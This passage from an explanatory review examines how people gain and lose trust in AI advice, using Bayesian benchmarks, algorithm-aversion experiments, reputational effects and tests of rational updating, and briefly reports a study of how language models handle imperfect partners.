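1. **The rational baseline** is the best score from always following the same side. Here it is 700.
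2. **The rational benchmark** is the best score from choosing case by case. Following the AI on long questions and the person on short ones gives 500 + 160 + 160 = 820.
3. **The benchmark held to the person's own reliance** is the best score available to someone who follows the AI as often as this person does. Say the person follows it in 220 of the 400 disagreements, compared with the ideal 200. The best way to do that is to follow it on all 200 long questions and 20 short ones, which gives 808.
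4. **The person's actual score** depends on which answers they accept. If they follow the AI on 130 long questions and 90 short ones, they get 724.

The most that anyone could gain from having both sets of answers is 820 − 700 = 120. Guo and colleagues express losses as shares of this amount:

reliance loss = (820 − 808)/120 = 10%

discrimination loss = (808 − 724)/120 = 70%

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases. The person has achieved the remaining 20% of the possible gain. If they reacted to an error by following the AI in exactly half of the disagreements, chosen at random, their reliance loss would be zero, but their score would fall to 700.

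Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues. Participants answered four-option questions from an American law school entrance test, earning one point for each right answer. An AI about as accurate as they were helped them, with one of three kinds of explanation or none. People and the AI together did better than either alone, but explanations did not improve results further. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people rely on the AI too much.

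Participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have. This excess lowered their performance very little, because a benchmark that followed the AI as often as they did scored almost as high as the rational benchmark. Most of their loss came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions, so telling them to trust the AI less would have done little good.

Discrimination loss depends on what the rational decision-maker can know. If every question in the data is unique, a computer that fits the data closely will identify in hindsight who was right each time. In the invented example, this would raise the benchmark from 820 to 900 and the discrimination loss from 70% to 78%. Guo and colleagues used such an upper bound in their main analysis, then grouped similar cases to get a lower bound. Discrimination was still the main source of loss in the law test.

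Choosing the right cases is also hard for computed policies. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) tested 260 configurations for routing cases between sources of answers, such as AI models and human raters. The gains over the better single source were small compared with those possible for an oracle that always picked a correct source. Some of the loss that looks like poor human judgment may therefore be unavoidable.

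Other measures of aided performance have no optimum. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* compared 36 students' response times when sorting shapes without help to their times with an aid that was right 82% of the time and with one that was right 50% of the time. When the aids' suggestions were correct, efficiency was generally the same as without help. This shows that the aids did not speed up processing, but it does not show how fast an ideal user would have been.

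### What the algorithm-aversion experiments measured

The airline-passenger task was one of several in which Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to bet on a model or a human forecaster. In their first experiment, 361 people predicted how well business students had done relative to their classmates. As in the airline task, participants differed in whose forecasts they saw in the first round, which had 15 forecasts instead of ten. They then chose whether to be paid for the model's forecasts or their own on ten more students, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

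The model's forecasts would have earned an average of $1.78 and participants' own $1.38, yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. This was a mistake when judged by average earnings across all participants, but each participant had seen at most 15 forecasts. The published sample sizes imply that 61 of the 90 people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model make smaller errors on average. An ideal observer with a weak prior might also have bet against the model after seeing what the other 29 saw.

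The choices of these 61 people are harder to justify. They were still less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, and Dietvorst and colleagues found the same in two of the three other experiments that allowed this comparison.

Participants also estimated how often each forecaster would come within five percentiles:

| What participants had seen | Model | Themselves |
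|---|---|---|
| Neither | 47% | 37% |
| Only their own forecasts | 48% | 27% |
| Only the model's forecasts | 28% | 33% |
| Both | 37% | 32% |
| Actual rate, from the earnings | 18% | 14% |

People who had watched only the model came to expect more accuracy from themselves than from it. If the model's accuracy had nothing to do with theirs, they should have kept their estimate of their own accuracy at about 37% and relied on themselves. But if its failures showed that the students' results were hard for anyone to predict, they should have lowered that estimate too, perhaps by enough that they would still expect the model to do better.

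An ideal observer for this experiment would need each person's prior beliefs about the model's reliability and their own, and how closely they expected the two to be related. Dietvorst and colleagues didn't need this information to test whether seeing errors makes people abandon a better forecaster, which was their aim. They compared beliefs between groups instead of measuring each person's beliefs before and after seeing errors. They also asked about beliefs only after participants had made their choice, so some answers may have been attempts to justify it.

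Some participants in the large airline experiment bet on themselves even though they expected the model to make perfect forecasts more often than they would. Among people with this expectation, 63% of those who had not seen the model perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. The payment also rewarded near misses, so betting on themselves did not necessarily contradict their beliefs. If it was a mistake, they made it in turning a belief into a decision, and a perfect belief update would not have prevented it.

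In another experiment, the payment rule changed people's reliance on the model mainly by changing their confidence in themselves. When participants earned a dollar for forecasts within 20 percentiles, they were less likely to choose the model than when payment depended on their average error, and probably also less likely than when forecasts had to be within five percentiles. Their confidence in the model was about the same as under the other rules (2.84 against 2.73 on a five-point scale), but their confidence in themselves was higher (3.20 against 2.67).

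Dietvorst and colleagues ran the large airline experiment as a replication because some similar studies had given weaker results, and it confirmed the effect. Their follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), qualifies the idea that people reject any algorithm that errs. It found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. When unsure of their own answer, most of Jones and colleagues' participants still gave in to an assistant that had made four errors out of four, which also shows that aversion is not universal.

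### When one error ends the learning

Many users find out whether an AI is right only by using it. If an error makes them stop, they won't see any later successes to correct a bad first impression. Researchers call this the hot stove effect.

The users in the earlier example are right 85% of the time on their own and start with a 90% estimate of the AI's accuracy and a prior strength of 10. An error among the first three answers lowers their estimate below 85%, so they switch to their own judgment. If the AI is really right 95% of the time, 14% of users will see such an error and abandon it for good, even though they updated their estimates perfectly.

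Users who stop relying on the AI after an error on its first answer may be giving up too soon. The counting observer then estimates the AI's reliability at 82%, but still assigns a 46% chance that its true reliability is above 85%, the user's own accuracy. Three correct answers in a row would bring the estimate back above 85%. A user with one task left should stop relying on the AI, but a user with a thousand left should probably accept a small expected loss for a while to learn more about how reliable it is. The ideal threshold for continuing is therefore lower than the user's own accuracy when many tasks remain.

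*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that the effect can occur even when people sample less without stopping completely. In one example, a learner sees two outcomes from a source whose true average is zero, then ten more if those two averaged above zero, or one more if they didn't. About 59% of these learners end up with an average below zero, because the extra outcomes dilute a lucky start more than an unlucky one.

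Denrell proves that the average belief of Bayesian learners stays equal to the mean of their prior. But if payoffs and priors are normally distributed and learners sample more after a good start, most of them end up with beliefs below that mean. A survey could therefore find that most users underrate an AI even if every user is an ideal observer.

Feedback can also depend on the decision itself. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (2023), Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan model a decision-maker who supervises a machine and learns whether it was right only if they act. A doctor who performs a biopsy finds out whether the patient had the disease, while a doctor who decides against it may not. They prove that such a decision-maker can remain undecided forever, regularly overruling the machine without ever fully ignoring it, or can wrongly conclude that the machine is better. Persistent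 overruling can therefore result from missing evidence, without any dislike of machines.

An optimal policy has to count what each choice will reveal. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, computed such policies for 324 scenarios and used them to judge language models that worked with imperfect partners. Each scenario had three stages, at which a model could, for example, rely on a partner, check its work or help it. Because the researchers specified all probabilities and costs, they could calculate for every option

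total expected cost = cost now + expected cost of the best choices afterwards

The best of the seven models, GPT-5.6 Sol, chose optimally at all three stages in 97% of scenarios, and the weakest did so in 57%. A common mistake was paying more for information than it was worth. In one scenario, six models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced later losses by only 0.046. Across 32 scenarios where the best choice was not to test, the seven models bought 108 tests, 61 of which could not improve any later decision.

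Chu and Huang also tested whether models responded correctly to different records of the same partner. In all 36 pairs of records, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its choice exactly when the optimal policy did, but both of its choices were optimal in only 86% of pairs. In one pair, the best response was to keep a basic contract after a success and move to a performance contract after a failure. Sonnet chose the performance contract after the success and an even more protective one after the failure. It was right to add protection after the failure, but it chose too much both times. Giving models the exact probabilities corrected some errors and caused others, which again shows that an accurate estimate of a partner's reliability doesn't guarantee the right response to it.

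### Reputation

People may also reject the advice of an AI they trust because of what others will think. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) models a worker who wants a manager to think they are skilled. A skilled worker predicts better than the firm's algorithm and an unskilled one predicts worse, but only the worker knows whether they are skilled. Predictions would be most accurate if unskilled workers followed the algorithm and skilled workers followed their own judgment. But then only skilled workers would overrule the algorithm, so overruling it would prove skill, and unskilled workers would start doing it too.

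In the stable outcome, unskilled workers overrule the algorithm some of the time. For example, suppose there are equal numbers of skilled and unskilled workers, and skilled workers are right 90% of the time, unskilled workers 60% and the algorithm 80%. In the solution to Weitzner's model for these values, unskilled workers overrule the algorithm in about 55% of disagreements, although they are right in only 27% of them. This lowers their accuracy to 69%, from the 80% they would get by always following the algorithm, and makes the whole workforce slightly less accurate than the algorithm alone.

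If errors then lower everyone's estimate of the algorithm's accuracy from 80% to 70%, unskilled workers overrule it in about 78% of disagreements. The algorithm is still more accurate than they are, so under the simple threshold they should change nothing. They overrule it more because doing so is now less likely to make them wrong, and because skilled workers also disagree with it more often, so disagreeing reflects better on a worker.

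A field experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) supports the idea that appearances affect reliance on AI. Almog hired 450 freelancers to categorise images with AI recommendations, and an evaluator's ratings helped decide who would get better-paid work. Some workers knew the evaluator would see only their accuracy, while others knew the evaluator would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Making switching visible reduced it from 30.5% to 26.2% of cases and reduced accuracy from 79.1% to 76.4%.

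Almog assigned workers to these groups at random and gave them the same AI, so different experiences of its reliability cannot explain the gap. Someone who inferred beliefs from behaviour would wrongly conclude that the second group trusted the AI less. A companion experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), removed any effect of reputation on pay, and people still used the AI less when others could see it.

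The freelancers' caution may have been sensible from their own point of view. Almog had told them that the evaluator would judge only their expected accuracy in the same AI-assisted task, but they seem to have doubted it. Almog later asked rehired workers to rate one another and based each rater's pay only on the accuracy of the person they rated. The raters penalised three additional uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer.

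## Whether any loss of trust can be made to look rational

Almog's freelancers show how a researcher who sees only behaviour can misread people's beliefs. A researcher who knows people's beliefs exactly can still misjudge how they arrived at them. This leads to an objection to every verdict of overreaction or underreaction:

1. An ideal observer needs a prior and a likelihood, and a real person's are private.
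2. Almost any single drop in trust would be correct under some prior and likelihood.
3. A researcher who reports a bias may therefore have shown only that the person assumed a different model.

Shmaya and Yariv (2016), in *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty*, give a general version of this argument. They show that any behaviour, including what looks like overconfidence or a refusal to change one's mind, is consistent with standard updating if nothing restricts how participants understand the experiment.

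### What a single drop can show

Suppose a user's estimate of an assistant's reliability drops from 90% to 20% after one error. A counting observer with a prior strength of 0.29 would lower its estimate by the same amount, and any other drop can be matched by choosing a different prior strength. The drop is compatible with Bayes' rule as long as a success would have raised the estimate to 97.8%, so that the possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities, still average 90%. A study that recorded only the response to the error could not rule out that the user updated rationally.

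A few kinds of lost trust cannot be made to look rational. Someone whose estimate is 90% breaks Bayes' rule, whatever their prior, if they would lower it after an error and also after a success. The two new estimates, weighted by how likely each outcome is, must average 90%, and two lower numbers cannot. Someone who is completely certain also breaks the rule if they change their mind, because Bayes' rule never changes a probability of 0% or 100%.

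Priors and likelihoods are only partly private, since Biswas and colleagues asked people how strong their priors were. Likelihoods are harder to find out. A user who loses a lot of trust after an error on an easy question may believe that only poor systems miss such questions.

The objection's conclusion is also stronger than its premises support. A prior that fits one drop in trust may not be the prior the person holds, and researchers can test its other predictions. For example, under the prior that explains the user's drop to 20%, that user's trust should have risen to 97.8% if the AI had succeeded instead.

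### Advice from an unknown process

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) studies a case where it is especially unclear which benchmark to use. (DGP stands for "data-generating process", here the process behind an AI's recommendations.) In the experiment, 377 participants each looked at 160 photographs of faces and stated the probability that the person was over 21. They then saw an AI's recommendation, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their answer. This produced 60,252 pairs of beliefs from before and after the recommendation. The AI was right about 76% of the time, compared with 62% for participants' first answers, but participants received no feedback.

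The researchers told 189 participants nothing about the AI. They told the other 188 how often it was right, overall and separately for people over and under 21. The experiment measured beliefs about faces, not about the AI's reliability, but those beliefs show how much weight people gave to its advice.

Kovach and colleagues found the same three patterns in both groups:

- When the AI confirmed a belief that was already near 0% or 100%, people hardly moved. Those who were at least 90% sure that someone was over 21 moved by an average of 0.8 points after "Over 21".
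- When the AI contradicted such a belief, people moved by 20 to 29 points on average.
- When the AI contradicted a belief close to 50%, they moved by only about 8 points.

Bayes' rule with the AI's average rates predicts almost the opposite. The AI said "Over 21" for 82.5% of the people who were over 21 and for 30% of those who were not, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.75. This should barely change a belief near 0%, but it should change one near 50% a lot. The last column of the table shows roughly how strong the advice would have to be, as a likelihood ratio in favour of what the AI said, to justify participants' average response:

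| First belief that the person is over 21 | AI's advice | Bayes' rule with average rates | Participants | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Over 21 | 7% | 32% | 18 |
| About 45% | Over 21 | 69% | 53% | 1.4 |
| About 55% | Under 21 | 23% | 47% | 1.4 |
| 97.6% | Under 21 | 91% | 78% | 12 |

By this benchmark, participants overreacted when the AI contradicted a near-certain belief and underreacted when they were unsure. But Kovach and colleagues say that no single Bayesian benchmark is correct. Participants who knew nothing about the AI had no likelihoods to put into Bayes' rule, so each could have assumed different ones. The informed group knew only the AI's average rates, but they needed its rates for faces that gave them the same impression as this one, because the AI was judging the same photograph and the same features could mislead both. The benchmark in the table leaves out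 this overlap, as did the best-fitting model of the radiologists.

Without that simplification, the Bayesian model can fit any change between two beliefs that are not exactly 0% or 100%. For example, a participant might think that when a face looks very young to them, the AI labels it "Over 21" for 90% of the people who really are over 21 and 5% of the rest, which gives the ratio of 18 in the first row. The same participant would have to think that the AI's advice was almost worthless for faces they were unsure about, and Bayes' rule allows them to hold both beliefs.

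The relaxed model still implies that a belief of exactly 0% or 100% never changes, and Kovach and colleagues argue that their data contradict this. Their evidence is weaker than it seems, because someone who sets a slider to 0% may mean 0.4%. A Bayesian could move from 0.4% to 30%, but only with a likelihood ratio of about 107.

A better reason to doubt the Bayesian explanation is that the AI did not behave as that explanation requires. Kovach and colleagues estimated how the AI's rates varied with participants' first beliefs. Bayes' rule predicted the revised beliefs only slightly better with these rates than with average rates (a mean squared error of 0.0530 against 0.0548). Judging from the published figures, predicting no change would have been more accurate than either, with an error of about 0.046.

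Rules that do not use likelihoods captured 91% to 95% of the predictable variation in people's answers, compared with 42% for a version of Grether's regression. Under one such rule, "weighted inertial updating", people keep their belief if it already agrees with the AI's advice, and otherwise move part of the way to a threshold. In the best-fitting version, the threshold for "Over 21" is 68%, and people move 41% of the way there. A belief of 2.5% rises to 29%, and a belief of 45% rises to 54%, close to the 32% and 53% in the data. Under a similar "contraction rule", people always move a fixed share of the way to one representative belief, such as 85% after "Over 21".

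No single rule described every participant. In Kovach and colleagues' person-by-person comparison, the best inertial rule made better predictions for 62% of participants and the Grether model for 38%.

### A loss of trust that mostly disappeared

Before asking whether a loss of trust was rational, researchers need to establish that it happened. Kovach and colleagues looked for one after advice that a participant would have considered an obvious mistake. They found 3,122 cases in which the AI contradicted a belief of at most 10% or at least 90%, the participant moved by no more than 5 points, and the participant had changed an earlier answer. Participants changed their answer on the next face after 10.7% of these cases, compared with 22.0% of other cases.

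People who rarely change their answers could produce this gap without losing any trust. They ignore more of the advice that contradicts them, so they account for more of the "obvious mistakes", and they are also likely to ignore the advice on the next face. Kovach and colleagues therefore controlled for the participant, the round, and both the first belief and the advice on the next face, which shrank the gap from 11.3 percentage points to a statistically insignificant 0.7. Average movement towards the AI's advice was still significantly lower after an obvious mistake, but only by 0.7 points.

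Comparing each participant with their own average could hide part of a lasting loss of trust. But participants responded to the AI in much the same way in both halves of the experiment, so a large lasting loss is unlikely.

### Doubt about the source

Participants may also doubt what researchers tell them. Noor and Yang show how this can make someone who appears to break Bayes' rule rational. In their model, a person believes with probability τ that the evidence comes from the process the researchers described, and otherwise that it comes from some other process:

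perceived likelihood = τ × stated likelihood + (1 − τ) × likelihood under the other process

The person then applies Bayes' rule to the perceived likelihoods. Take the system that is right either 95% or 70% of the time, and a user who is 90% sure of having the better kind. The table compares a user who believes these figures with two who give a 20% chance to another explanation:

| What the user suspects | Chance of an error, better system | Chance of an error, worse system | Belief after an error |
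|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 30% | 60% |
| The researchers scripted the answers, and half are wrong for either system | 14% | 34% | 79% |
| The better system never errs and the worse one always does | 4% | 44% | 45% |

All three users follow Bayes' rule, but a researcher who assumed full trust would say the second underreacted and the third overreacted. The suspicion about scripting is plausible, since Biswas and colleagues scripted their AI's errors.

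Noor and Yang also show how to detect such doubt. A person who fully trusts the stated process responds only to the likelihood ratio, while a person who doubts it may also respond to how rare the evidence is. Their example is a text message asking for money. Suppose a relative and an acquaintance are each twice as likely to ask for money if they need it as if they don't. The request is plausible from the relative, but an acquaintance would send it so rarely that a scam is the more likely explanation. Noor and Yang prove that someone who responds to rarity in this way, but satisfies the other properties of Bayesian updating that they list, must behave as the formula describes. In Grether's model and other prominent non-Bayesian models, only the likelihood ratio matters.

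Researchers could apply this to AI by comparing two experiments with the same likelihood ratio. In the second, the system would be right either 99.5% or 97% of the time, so errors would be much rarer than in the first, but the ratio would still be 1/6. A trusting user would again fall to 60%, and someone who gives all evidence too little weight would also fall as far as before. The user who suspects scripting would fall only to 88%, compared with 79% in the first experiment. The comparison works only if people are equally suspicious both times, and a claim of 99.5% accuracy might make them more suspicious.

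### Ways to narrow the choice of model

Researchers can limit the possible models by telling participants how the AI works, but participants may not adopt the figures they are given. Kovach and colleagues told one group that the AI was right 76% of the time, but that group's average estimate at the end was 68%, almost the same as the 67% in the other group. Bland and Rosokha (2021) found strong evidence that participants' initial beliefs about an uncertain process do not match what researchers tell them, even though most of their participants learned by Bayes' rule. Noor and Yang cite an experiment by Hu in which 95% of participants behaved as if they were not completely confident in the process described to them.

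Biswas and colleagues asked people for their priors before showing them any evidence. This leaves less room for alternative explanations, although the answers are noisy. Researchers could also ask about likelihoods, such as how often people think a good assistant and a bad one would each get a particular question wrong.

A prior also has to fit every change in a person's trust. The user whose trust fell from 90% to 70% after one error could be a counting observer with a prior strength of 3.5, whose trust would fall to 57% after a second error. If the user's trust falls to 40% instead, no counting observer fits, though an observer that expects the system to change still might.

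A longer record of someone's responses can rule out more of the beliefs that would make a loss of trust rational. When participants in Kovach and colleagues' study were nearly certain that someone was over 21, their confidence fell by an average of 20 points if the AI contradicted them and rose by less than 1 point if it agreed. Bayes' rule requires the expected falls and rises to balance, so participants would have to expect a contradiction less than about 4% of the time. A Bayesian could begin with that belief but should have started to give it up, because the AI disagreed with participants' first judgments on 37.5% of all faces (though probably less often when they felt sure). Participants still responded in the same way in the second half of the study.

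### A test that needs no likelihoods

A Bayesian's expected upward and downward changes in belief cancel out, so researchers can test whether people update rationally without knowing which likelihoods they have in mind. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, developed the test that Augenblick and colleagues used on betting and share prices. For a Bayesian, expected movement (the sum of squared changes in belief) equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, where the uncertainty of a belief with probability p is p × (1 − p).

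The two-version assistant provides a small example. A user is 90% sure of having the better version and sees one answer:

| Outcome | Probability | Belief after | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 10% | 45% | 0.2025 | −0.1575 |
| Success | 90% | 95% | 0.0025 | 0.0425 |
| Average | | 90% | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |

If the user's trust instead fell to 20% after an error, average movement would be 0.051 and the average reduction 0.031, a sign of overreaction. If it fell only to 70%, the figures would be 0.006 and 0.026, a sign of underreaction.

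The equality holds because, for a change from p to a new belief q,

movement − reduction in uncertainty = (2p − 1) × (p − q)

A Bayesian's expected q is p, so the right-hand side averages to zero. The formula shows that the test measures whether beliefs drift towards 50% more than they should. It can't detect a mistake in a change that starts from exactly 50%, because 2p − 1 is then zero.

The test also can't judge a single drop in trust, because even an ideal observer's movement after an error far exceeds its reduction in uncertainty. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using the test only when total movement in the data is at least 3. Reaching that total with the two-version assistant would take about 130 users who each saw one answer.

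The test also requires beliefs to be probabilities of a definite event. Augenblick and Rabin prove that almost any sequence of expected values, however volatile, could be likely for some Bayesian if nothing limits the scale of the outcomes. Trust ratings have no such limit. Reliability estimates must lie between 0% and 100%, but their expected movement depends on how uncertain the person is about the reliability. For a counting observer at 90% with a prior strength of 10, total expected movement is at most 0.09/11, or about 0.008. Researchers would therefore need to know people's prior strength to use the test on reliability estimates.

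Careless answers look like overreaction. If reports vary randomly around people's true beliefs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, each change adds 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 to expected movement relative to the expected reduction in uncertainty, almost a quarter of the 0.0225 in the example. But someone who overlooks an error altogether can pass the test, because their beliefs match those of a Bayesian who never received that evidence.

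The most important requirement for the objection is that the starting belief be right on average, even if the researcher doesn't know it. Suppose users are 90% sure of having the better version, but only half of them have it. They will see errors 30% of the time instead of the 10% they expect. Even if they update perfectly, their average movement will be 0.0625 while their uncertainty rises by an average of 0.0175, so they will appear to overreact. Smaller mistakes in the starting belief matter less. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, the test rarely rejected Bayesian learners who started at 60% when they should have started at 50%.

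Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events. The volunteers' beliefs moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. Careless reporting alone could explain this only if reports near 50% varied by about 13 points, which Augenblick and Rabin consider implausibly large.

To test trust in AI, researchers could tell participants that nine in ten assistants are the better version and assign them at random in that proportion. After each answer, participants would state the probability that they had the better version. Researchers could then check whether starting beliefs were close to 90% and whether the movement in beliefs matched the reduction in uncertainty. They would not need to know how often participants thought each version made mistakes.

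### Yardstick, model of the mind and norm

How much the objection matters depends on what researchers use the ideal observer for. When they use it as a yardstick, it gives them a number computed from stated assumptions, such as the slope of 0.52 in Biswas and colleagues' experiment. That number is valid regardless of how people arrived at their reports, and other researchers can recompute it with different assumptions to see whether the conclusion changes.

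Researchers who use the observer as a model of the mind make a stronger claim, that people reason in a similar way. Their model has to predict people's answers better than rival models do, and a good fit is weak evidence for it if it could have fitted any answers. Kovach and colleagues measured this flexibility by fitting each rule to invented data. The simplest inertial rule, which has one adjustable parameter, fitted the invented data worst, yet fitted the real data much better than the Grether model did.

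To use the ideal observer as a norm, researchers have to argue that people *should* have updated as it does. This requires a prior and a likelihood that a reasonable person would hold in that situation. The user whose trust fell from 90% to 20% after one error may have followed Bayes' rule but started from a prior that nothing they knew could justify.

Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2025), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, show that non-Bayesian updating can outperform Bayesian updating when the learner's model of the world is wrong. For example, when the ship classifier's reliability rises from 55% to 95%, even a slow delta rule approaches the new value faster than a counting observer that wrongly assumes fixed reliability. But a Bayesian who believed the reliability was fixed would not keep giving recent outcomes extra weight, as the delta rule does.

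Noor and Yang respond to uncertainty about where evidence comes from by adding possibilities to the model and keeping Bayes' rule. A user of the ship classifier could do this by allowing for changes in its reliability, but only if they thought of that possibility.
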